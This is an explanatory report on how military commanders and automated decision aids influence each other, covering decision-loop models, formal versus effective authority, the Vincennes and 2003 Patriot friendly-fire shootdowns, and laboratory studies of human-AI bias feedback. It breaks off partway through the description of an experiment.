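# How military commanders and automated decision aids change each other, and who then holds the decision

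## Decision loops, decision aids and command authority

A military decision aid, which military texts call a decision support system, is software that filters information, ranks options or recommends actions that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces want such software partly because drones, satellites and other sensors send in more material than people can read. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes three uses. An aid can describe a situation by collecting and displaying reports from many sources, predict what is likely to happen next by using past data, or prescribe by advising on a course of action. A course of action is a proposed plan for reaching a military objective, and a commander is usually given several. In all three uses a person can still make the final choice, but it is harder to establish whether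 that person could have changed the outcome.

A decision loop is a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, in which the results of one round feed the next. For example, a brigade headquarters is looking for the guns shelling its bridge. A drone films a line of trees, and the decision aid's image classifier marks four shapes as probable guns and puts one at the top of a list with a score of 0.87. That entry is a target nomination, which is a proposal, made before anyone authorises an attack, to consider a person, object or place for attack. An officer compares the entry with a radio intercept, a lawyer looks at the houses nearby, the commander approves, and a battery fires. The staff judges from a second drone's film that the gun is gone and enters the result in the database. The next morning, the list starts with the other three shapes, and the staff now thinks of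 tree lines as places where guns hide.

The best-known model of such a loop is the "OODA loop" of the American military theorist John Boyd, named for observation, orientation, decision and action. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, which popular versions leave out by drawing the loop as a circle and treating speed around it as the whole point. Orientation is the mixture of experience, culture and earlier impressions through which a commander interprets new reports. It shapes what people observe, decide and do, and the results shape the next orientation. The brigade's belief about tree lines is a small part of its orientation. Once the classifier's scores reflect a similar belief, the aid takes part in the stage that guides the other three. Critics have called Boyd's loop simplistic and hard to test.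 Johnson defends it as an analogy, not as a tested theory of war.

The commander who approved the strike used command authority, the lawful right and duty to decide, give orders and answer for them. Swain and Pierce (2017) define command in *The Officer at Work* as the authority that a member of the armed forces lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment. Software has neither rank nor assignment, so by this definition no decision aid can hold command authority, whatever it does in practice.

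The chain of command is harder to trace in a networked force than in a brigade using its own drone and guns, because units, sensors and headquarters share data and can act on one another's information across the usual chain. The US Department of Defense (styled the Department of War since September 2025) is pursuing such a force under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Johnson expects that generals who can watch drone footage will be tempted to direct platoons from afar, and calls them "tactical generals". Johnson also expects junior officers who no longer make those decisions to lack the experience when an enemy jams the link and they have to. Bode adds that several people and several aids may be involved at once, with one aid's output serving as another's input. The officer who approves a strike can therefore be several steps removed from the first judgement that led to it.

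Writers on the subject usually classify people by their position relative to the decision loop. In Bode's account, a human in the loop must authorise the use of force, either by considering a particular target or by choosing from a list. A human on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a short time in which to veto. The brigade commander above is in the loop. An air defence crew is on the loop if it sets its battery to fire automatically at incoming rockets and keeps a hand near the stop button. Neither term specifies what the person knows. Bode warns that somebody placed at the end of the process may supply only the appearance of control. This report calls that nominal human control, meaning that a person formally approves an action but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to judge it.

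### How people and aids change each other

Mutual influence means that people change a decision aid's settings, data or behaviour, and the aid changes their attention, trust, skill or choices.

People begin shaping a decision aid long before the war. Workers label thousands of images as gun, truck or neither, and the classifier reproduces their judgements, including their mistakes. In the headquarters, an officer can strike a nomination off the list. She can also change the threshold for what the aid shows. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 makes the list longer, with more real guns and probably more false ones. She can instruct the aid to put guns before radars or to leave out anything close to a hospital. Developers can retrain the model on new data, perhaps after the enemy has changed its camouflage. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, point out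 that the work of programmers and labellers has become "invisible" by the time anyone uses the system. A brigade officer who reads a score of 0.87 cannot tell from it whether the labellers agreed with one another.

A decision aid first influences people by selecting what they see, since nobody can question a report that a filter has already dropped. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that software has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it shapes what they are shown without disclosing what it left out. Ranking is a weaker form of this influence, because a staff with forty nominations and one hour will start at the top of the list and may not reach the bottom.

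Peter Layton argues in *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that decision aids favour what people can count. People can count destroyed vehicles but not an enemy commander's loss of nerve, so Layton expects staffs with such aids to drift towards wars of attrition. He suggests that the war in Ukraine, which became static in 2023, may be an example, but says nobody could prove it. His more useful point may be that designers can choose how much weight to give the human or the machine, and that the weighting will be set by default if they don't.

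Bode notes that operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire, too little time for any real assessment of the target. People can also trust a decision aid too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, and Johnson cites studies in which people deferred more to machines when they were hurried and under stress. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting an automated recommendation that should have been accepted. Loss of practice acts most slowly, as officers who stop looking at raw film lose the skill they would need to contradict the classifier.

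Commanders and decision aids can change each other even if the aid does not learn from its users. Some aids do learn during use, so an officer's correction at ten o'clock changes the scores at eleven. Others stay the same until developers issue an update. Correcting one of these removes one entry from one list, and the correction has a wider effect only if somebody saves it, sends it back and uses it in the next version. The officer adapts continually with either kind of aid. She may notice that it performs poorly at night, or grow so used to the problem that she stops noticing it.

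Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, wrote down a model of the first kind. It tracks six quantities over time: the operator's expertise, the aid's competence, their shared picture of the situation, the operator's trust, the authority delegated to the aid, and the operator's mental workload. The equation for the aid says, in words:

change in competence = (a × feedback from the operator) − (b × volatility of the surroundings)

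If an aid cannot learn in use, the first term is zero between updates, so only the second remains and competence decays as the war moves away from the training data. Maathuis and Cools ran their model on an imagined one-hour planning session for a cyber attack on an air defence network in a coastal city. Operator and aid both improved in the first half hour. Then, in a volatile environment, trust collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce the aid's authority. The score that weighed military advantage against expected harm to civilians stayed positive for only 44 per cent of the session. All the starting values were assumptions, so the run shows how such feedback could behave but is not evidence about real staffs. One equation also seems to contradict its own explanation, because as printed it makes the operator's workload fall faster the more of the work she does by hand.

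### Formal and effective authority

In companies, too, the person who signs off on a decision may not control it. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they hardly control, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Below, "effective authority" means what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, the practical ability to determine a decision, which includes the ability to notice and reject a wrong recommendation.

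Their model explains why a sensible superior may give that ability up. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project out of several, and some of the projects would do serious damage, so an uninformed person would sooner do nothing than pick at random. The subordinate finds out what all the projects are worth with probability e. The superior does her own checking and finds out with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply the more certain she wants to be. Her best project is worth B to her. The project that the subordinate likes best is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If the superior has the right to decide, she can expect

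E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own best project. The second covers those in which only the subordinate is informed and she approves his suggestion. Approving is rational because his suggestion is worth something on average, while a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. In these cases the subordinate has effective authority without formal authority.

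How much should she check? Up to the point at which a little more checking costs what it brings in:

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the cost of that last bit of checking. If α and e are both 0.5, the bracket is 0.75 and checking pays well. If both are 0.95, the bracket is about 0.10. The better and more loyal the subordinate, the less reason there is to look over his shoulder, and the more completely he decides.

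Applying the model to software is an analogy, since an aid has no career to think about. For an aid, α would stand for how closely its scoring matches what the commander wants. But the main result requires only that checking takes effort and that the aid is usually right, and both are plausible in a headquarters. Reduced checking is then not a sign of laziness. However, the superior in the model knows α and e, while a commander has to guess them. If she guesses too high, she checks too little, which is another way to arrive at automation bias, and guessing too low probably leads to algorithm aversion.

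Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift effective authority to subordinates while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload. When a superior has m subordinates, the burden on her depends on her total checking, mE. In the original model, subordinates work harder when supervision is looser. Software does not, so its effort, e, stays fixed, and under the equation ten times as many nominations means one tenth of the chance that she has understood any particular one. Urgency has a similar effect because it leaves no time to investigate. So does repeated dealing, in which a superior acquires a reputation for stepping in only when the matter is important.

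They also describe an arrangement, "contingent delegation", that looks much like a human on the loop. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards, but stopping him has drawbacks. She will do so only if the gain outweighs them, and will let smaller errors stand even when she has seen them. A supervisor with a veto over an automatic battery may be in the same position, since switching the battery off in the middle of an attack is itself dangerous. Knowing that a supervisor has a veto is therefore of little use until we also know the drawbacks of using it.

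Aghion and Tirole assume two parties and ask which of them decides. Bode doubts that the parties separate so cleanly. She understands agency as the capacity to decide and act, and argues that when people work with AI, this capacity arises from the interaction and belongs to neither side alone. She calls this distributed agency. She criticises the habit in military planning of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best, as though their strengths stayed fixed when they work together. Combining them creates new weaknesses, such as the long-documented difficulty people have in staying vigilant while monitoring a machine. People also shape the machine's contribution, since programmers and labellers made the machine.

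Bode places such arrangements along a spectrum, from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. The spectrum has no units, so two observers could place the same headquarters at different points, but it can show differences that the phrase "in the loop" hides. She suggests that giving the machine more agency may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. She also insists that legal responsibility and blame are not shared between human and machine as agency is. International law has to be addressed to humans, so the person at the end of the process may still be identified as the decision-maker despite having had limited influence on the decision. Bode calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term she takes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish and which refers to the part of a car built to absorb a crash.

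### Can a loop confirm its own outputs?

The accounts so far concern a single decision, but a more serious worry is what happens over many rounds. Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University in the United States, argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that a decision loop can become "self-referential". In their account, the aid filters and ranks information before any person engages with it, and because it is fast and consistent, people come to doubt it less. Authority meanwhile spreads across the designers who built the system, the commanders who authorised it and the operators who watch it. The effects of each action then come back through the same data systems that informed the decision, so staffs infer outcomes they used to observe. Eventually, commanders act on how well the system's outputs agree with one another and lose touch with events on the ground.

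In a hypothetical case, an aid nominates ten buildings as command posts, but three are ordinary houses. All ten collapse under fire. If damage assessors check only whether each building fell, the database records ten successes, and the staff sees an accuracy of 100 per cent when the true figure is 70. If developers then retrain the aid on those records, the three houses become examples of command posts. An aid that is never retrained is only partly safer, because the false record still raises the staff's trust in its next list. An independent source, such as an intercept showing that the enemy's command posts were still transmitting, would break this feedback loop.

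This mechanism is coherent but lacks support as a description of existing headquarters. Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's thinking "measurable" but report no measurement. In the second part of the essay, they say that early deployments in intelligence work have already shown options narrowing before any human review, but they do not name a deployment. Their remedy, Synthesized Command and Control, relies on compulsory human checkpoints and decision logs that others can audit. A week later, Annett and Giordano (2026) took the argument further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, writing that it is already far too late by the time a system asks someone to approve or veto a particular strike.

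Other writers expect AI to make human judgement more important. Johnson bases this on the nature of war. Learned models perform badly where data are sparse or somebody has tampered with them. Both problems are common in war, and the enemy also deliberately changes how it fights. A model trained on earlier fighting cannot detect that the fighting has changed, so people have to notice and decide when to alter the model's task or its data. Johnson also thinks that confining the software to small tactical decisions does not help, because small decisions in war can have strategic effects.

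Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which makes the good data and clear judgement used with it more valuable. A Georgia Tech summary of their work divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and defines judgement as working out which action fits one's goals and values. If a classifier gives a 0.87 probability that a shape is a gun, someone must still judge how much risk to the people in the next house is justified by attacking it.

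Part of Johnson's 2022 argument is out of date. It concerned narrow systems trained on fixed datasets, but later general-purpose models can take in new instructions and facts without retraining. His point about goals and values does not depend on systems needing to be retrained.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Johnson, like Goldfarb and Lindsay, writes about how much judgement is needed, while Annett and Giordano write about how much is left once an aid has been in use for some time. Both camps could be right, which would be the worst outcome, because judgement would become scarcer as it became more valuable. Johnson comes close to saying this when he warns that AI might displace human skill in command just when it is most in demand. In practice, the camps differ over whether officers who work with an aid for months still catch its errors, which is a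 factual question whose answer will vary between headquarters.

### Two officers with the same approval rate

Counting how often officers approve an aid's recommendations does not show who holds the decision. Two invented officers, Major Hale and Major Orr, each receive 100 recommendations and approve 95.

| | Major Hale | Major Orr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound recommendations received | 95 | 90 |
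| Unsound recommendations received | 5 | 10 |
| Sound ones approved | 95 | 85 |
| Unsound ones approved | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

Hale receives 5 unsound recommendations and rejects only those. Orr receives 10 unsound recommendations, accepts them all, and rejects 5 sound ones, showing both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same morning. His headquarters would have done better with automatic approval, which would have let through the same 10 errors but kept the 5 sound recommendations he rejected. Both officers have formal authority, but on this evidence only Hale has effective authority. A log of approvals and rejections would not show this difference, because each officer rejected 5 recommendations.

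Telling them apart requires knowing, from a source other than the aid, which recommendations were unsound. This is why the self-confirming loop matters. If the damage assessment marks all 10 of Orr's bad approvals as successes, he will appear wrong only in the 5 cases where he said no, and he may conclude that he should reject fewer recommendations. A rejection rate is no better a guide, because an anxious officer who rejects every twentieth recommendation to show that he is paying attention would have the same rate as Hale.

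A commander does not lose authority merely by depending on accurate information. Commanders have long relied on scouts, maps and radar that they could not check in every detail. If Hale's aid improves until all 100 recommendations are sound, she will approve all 100, and she keeps her authority as long as she could still recognise a bad one and has the time and standing to stop it. After a long run of good recommendations, it is hard to know whether she still could, because none of them has tested her ability to catch a bad one.

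## Aegis and Patriot: crews and automated air defence

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are air defence systems that use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, then guide their own missiles to hit them. Crews have relied on both since the 1980s. Neither system learns from its crew, so its behaviour changes only when people alter its settings or software. Aegis and Patriot crews have shot down an Iranian airliner, a British bomber and an American fighter, none of which was attacking them.

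Both systems follow the same steps. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The crew or the computer then labels the track as friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence for the label includes the object's speed and location, any radar signals it emits, and its answer to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Finally, the crew or the computer launches a missile.

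A crew can hand these steps over one at a time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, matched the modes of the two systems:

| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crew labels each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer labels tracks | Identification doctrine, with further rules for IFF queries and for deleting false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
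| The computer picks out threats and the crew fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless the crew stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

### Conditions set in advance

On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" means rules in the software as well as written guidance. The captain and officers enter conditions such as range, altitude, speed and course, and the computer applies them to every track. A captain who switches on Auto-Special has therefore decided what kind of aircraft the ship will fire at before the radar detects one.

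The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes had several rules switched on when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. Rear Admiral William Fogarty listed them in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). One rule sent an IFF query once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Another labelled an unknown track "assumed enemy" if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Two more were supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles. The airliner flew through both bands, but Fogarty found that no target had set off an alert. A close-defence gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

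The rule that probably mattered most was an instruction to crews from the task force headquarters to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Under the rules of engagement, a ship normally needed positive identification before firing, but not against an aircraft showing hostile intent, and captains were not to absorb a first attack. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, so it was presumed to be an enemy from the start.

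The aircraft could overcome that presumption by answering the ship's radio warnings or turning away. The task force had set this test, and a harmless aircraft could easily fail it. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with two control centres, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. In the month before, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, only two of them to commercial aircraft.

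### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were already shelling Iranian gunboats, which had fired on the cruiser's helicopter, when the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. One of the cruiser's guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where Captain Rogers and his staff were directing the battle. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

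The first error concerned the airliner's transponder, which was sending code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that civil and military aircraft both use. The ship's identification supervisor had selected the track while the aircraft was still near the runway and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF indicator accepted replies only from within a window of distances, which he had to move by hand, so the window stayed over the airfield as the airliner flew on. He then saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty judged that it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because a layer of air over the Gulf was carrying radio signals much further than usual. Nobody ever confirmed the source. The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, recorded Mode III and no Mode II.

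The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Another crew member then attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screens in front of the captain, so one person's guess became part of the display everybody else saw. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that entering the aircraft into the system as an F-14 made a "positive, authoritative identification". One officer suggested "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

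The second error concerned altitude. In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. Magnetic tapes from the ship's computers allowed investigators to compare the system's data with what the crew reported or remembered.

| | Recorded on the tapes | Reported or remembered by members of the crew |
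| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF reply | Mode III, 6760 only | Mode II, 1100; Mode III, often given as 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| Altitude at launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet | Mostly between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| Movement | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, killing all 290 people aboard.

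Trained operators reported the reverse of what was on their consoles. Altitude appeared as a figure on each operator's small read-out, and the large screens could not show it in real time. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude, or that he misread one figure for the other. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered a broader explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, may have unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief. Memory added to the confusion. One operator was sure that he had seen 7,800 feet, but according to Fogarty he saw that figure about half a minute after the missiles struck, when the wreck was falling through that height.

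The wrong speed may have a separate source. The airliner's track number had changed early on from 4474 to 4131 as ships combined their data, and a British warship then sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At about 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. That track showed a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later gave for the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not mixed up the tracks, and the match could be a coincidence.

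Captain Rogers had removed a check before reaching the Gulf by putting a trusted officer beside him to run the air battle and advise him. This left the ship's regular air warfare coordinator working largely as a console operator. The trusted officer also had to speak for the ship on the radio. He passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at his read-out, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers, whose screen was set to follow the gunboats, relied on him. The task force commander agreed to the attack by radio but had no time to verify anything. Under the ship's standing orders, only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons, so the adviser had no formal authority over the shot. But he was the person best placed to correct the captain's belief, because he could have caught the false report by glancing at his console.

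Officers disagreed within the investigation itself about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the track the same way without the F-14 label, because it would still have been an assumed enemy that was closing and silent. If Crowe was right, the headquarters instruction about tracks from Iran affected the result more than anything the crew misread. But Rogers had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line at which he had permission to fire, which suggests that he was still weighing the evidence.

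All three men served in the chain of command whose conduct they were judging, and Iran supplied neither the flight recorder nor any wreckage. The tapes recorded button presses at many consoles, but the investigators could not recover what information the captain and his air warfare adviser had displayed on theirs.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, writes instead that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. The US Department of Defense investigation supports neither account.

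Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The computer had the correct position, speed, altitude and Mode III code. The code did not establish that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. The crew had typed in the "F-14" tag. The airliner was flying far too low and slow for the automatic identification rule described above to have labelled it.

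Aegis therefore had the right measurements but did not interpret them, so the crew had no recommendation to overrule. Checking its data would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to the report of a descent, but not whether it was an airliner.

Officers on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the cruiser, were following the same aircraft. One judged it no threat to his own ship, noted that it was at 11,000 feet, and turned his attention elsewhere. Another crew member recalled recognising it as a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for the regular airline service. He also recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The two ships shared tracks over a data link, and the Vincennes had tactical command of the Sides, but the assessments made aboard the Sides did not reach Captain Rogers.

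### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft, whereas the Vincennes's system had not classified its target.

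The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified hostile missiles by flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. One category was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would have been aimed at the battery itself. The criteria for this category covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. As the Tornado began its descent, its profile met the criteria, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

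The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which gave no warning in the cockpit. A second IFF check would have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but the battery had not loaded the codes, probably because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft that other units had.

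The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had focused on generic threats and covered little about false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could not have known this, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

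This comes close to nominal human control. The crew launched the missile and could have declined to, but their only check on the computer's classification was the IFF query, and the Tornado's failure to reply appeared to confirm that classification. The engineers who set the criteria and the planners who routed returning aircraft without regard to the Patriot batteries had better opportunities to prevent the shootdown. US Central Command's investigators reached a narrower conclusion. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they blamed the transponder failure, found that the crew had followed existing procedures, and found no negligence.

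The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado incident, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, its main finding was that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that of other sensors. It still called Patriot a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The system appears to have shot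 down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The operating mode alone does not show how much control a crew had. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. The Ministry of Defence states that the Patriot crew launched the missile in the Tornado case, but does not name the mode.

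*Patriot Wars*, John Hawley's CNAS study of Patriot crews, draws on the Army's long experience with the system. Its foreword attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. On the human side, Kahn and colleagues quote research on the same crews which says that operators were nominally in control but trusted the automation so uncritically that they had in effect ceded control to it. Another researcher they quote says that a semiautomatic system with a badly trained staff is fully automatic in practice. By this reasoning, switching from automatic to semiautomatic mode adds only a button press unless operators have the training and independent information to give them a reason to refuse.

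### Were the Army and Navy biased in opposite directions?

Kahn and colleagues attribute the two disasters to organisational differences. They argue that the systems are alike, but that the Army's doctrine and training favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy's favoured people's. They cite the Army's default automatic mode, criticism that its training consisted of "rote drills", and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, which had raised confidence in the system. They also cite the Navy's use of several qualified sailors to identify a track, and a warning in a Navy training manual that IFF equipment may malfunction.

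The Army half of the explanation is fairly well supported. The British inquiry, which had access to statements from American witnesses, reached the same view of Patriot training. It also found that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had delayed firing, and a crew less ready to believe the symbol might have waited. But the inquiry listed training as only one of eight contributory factors, and missing codes, missing radios and a transponder that was not working would have hindered a sceptical crew too.

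The Navy half of the argument is weaker. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes and cannot show how the Navy trained that crew. Kahn and colleagues also present the case as harm from a bias against automation, but Fogarty's evidence does not show this, because nobody saw the correct altitude and rejected it. The crew believed an electronic reading that belonged to another aircraft, and the captain's adviser believed his colleagues, so any bias was towards the account that the whole room already shared.

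The comparison also rests on very few cases, 15 years apart. The Aegis crew was fighting gunboats from a turning ship, while the Patriot crew was waiting in the desert for ballistic missiles. Separating the effect of organisation from that of circumstances would require error rates for both services over many engagements, which Kahn and colleagues do not provide.

*Machine Failing* (2024) gives a rival explanation, which traces accidents to how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as two of its four cases. This explanation fits several problems that existed before either crew came on watch. The IFF window had to be moved by hand, the large screens didn't show altitude, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, makes the stronger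 claim that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Vincennes is at least a partial counterexample, because the captain himself weakened oversight when he rearranged his staff.

### What people changed afterwards

Neither system adapted to its mistakes. The Vincennes's computers recorded the airliner's climb, but the recording would not have changed the ship's next engagement if the tapes had stayed aboard. At 07:19 the ship wrongly reported shooting down an F-14, and eight minutes later the task force confirmed the kill in a message up the chain of command. Correction began when headquarters learned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. A courier took the tapes off the ship two days after the shootdown, and analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used them to work out the airliner's altitude.

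The changes then proposed covered software, procedure and crews. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and wanted designers to separate crucial information from the rest. He also asked for a formal process for designating targets and a stronger role for the air warfare coordinator, whose superior would no longer also serve as radio talker. Officers would have to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, before the captain acted on them. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that all tracks from Iran be treated as assumed enemies, and suggested a programme to test how people perform under stress in such ships. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. These plans and orders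 do not show how well the changes worked. Nobody was disciplined, and the one administrative censure that Crist had reported was to be withdrawn.

After the Tornado was shot down, the British mostly changed the aircraft and its procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and for each aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the recommendations were being carried out. They would help a crew on the ground only indirectly, by making it less likely that a friendly aircraft would fail to identify itself.

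The Army updates Patriot's software in numbered versions, called post-deployment builds, and tests them with soldiers before release. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, described a trial of Build 7 that ran from May 2012 to January 2013. Through these updates, a lesson from one war can reach the next crew if somebody turns it into a requirement and the tests include the situation that went wrong. In 2005 DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

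However, developers do not always act on a known fault. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe was "not exactly a surprise". The board said it remained puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

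## Laboratory experiments on repeated human and AI interaction

Researchers cannot rerun the Vincennes incident with a different display, but in a laboratory they can give hundreds of people the same task and know every right answer because they designed it. They can also repeat the exchange between person and machine often enough to see whether an error shrinks or grows.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of such experiments with 1,401 participants. They tested whether a machine could learn a small human bias, amplify it and pass it back to people. They use "bias" to mean an error that goes in the same direction on average, such as calling too many faces sad.

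### A bias passes from people to a machine and back

In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people each judged whether the faces in 100 arrays of 12 were on average more sad or more happy, seeing each array for half a second. The faces came from an earlier study and were blends of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" for 53.08 per cent of all arrays, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first block of trials, and it shrank as participants practised.

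Next, Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier, a convolutional neural network, on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65.33 per cent of 300 new arrays as more sad, a bias of about 15 points, compared with 3 in the human answers. The same network trained on the correct answers was right 96 per cent of the time and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers.

The cause seems to be noise in the participants' answers, which were right only 63 per cent of the time and so gave the network little reliable information about faces. Favouring the more common answer was an easy way for the network to match more of the training data. Glickman and Sharot checked this with two artificial sets of answers. When they switched 3 per cent of the correct answers to "more sad", the trained network had a bias of 3 points, no more than they had put in. When they used random answers with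 the same small lean, the network classified every array as more sad. The level of agreement among the people who labelled a military classifier's training images is therefore important.

A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" for 49.9 per cent, so as a group they had no bias. For the next 300 arrays, each person gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then switch. They switched 32.72 per cent of the time when the network disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

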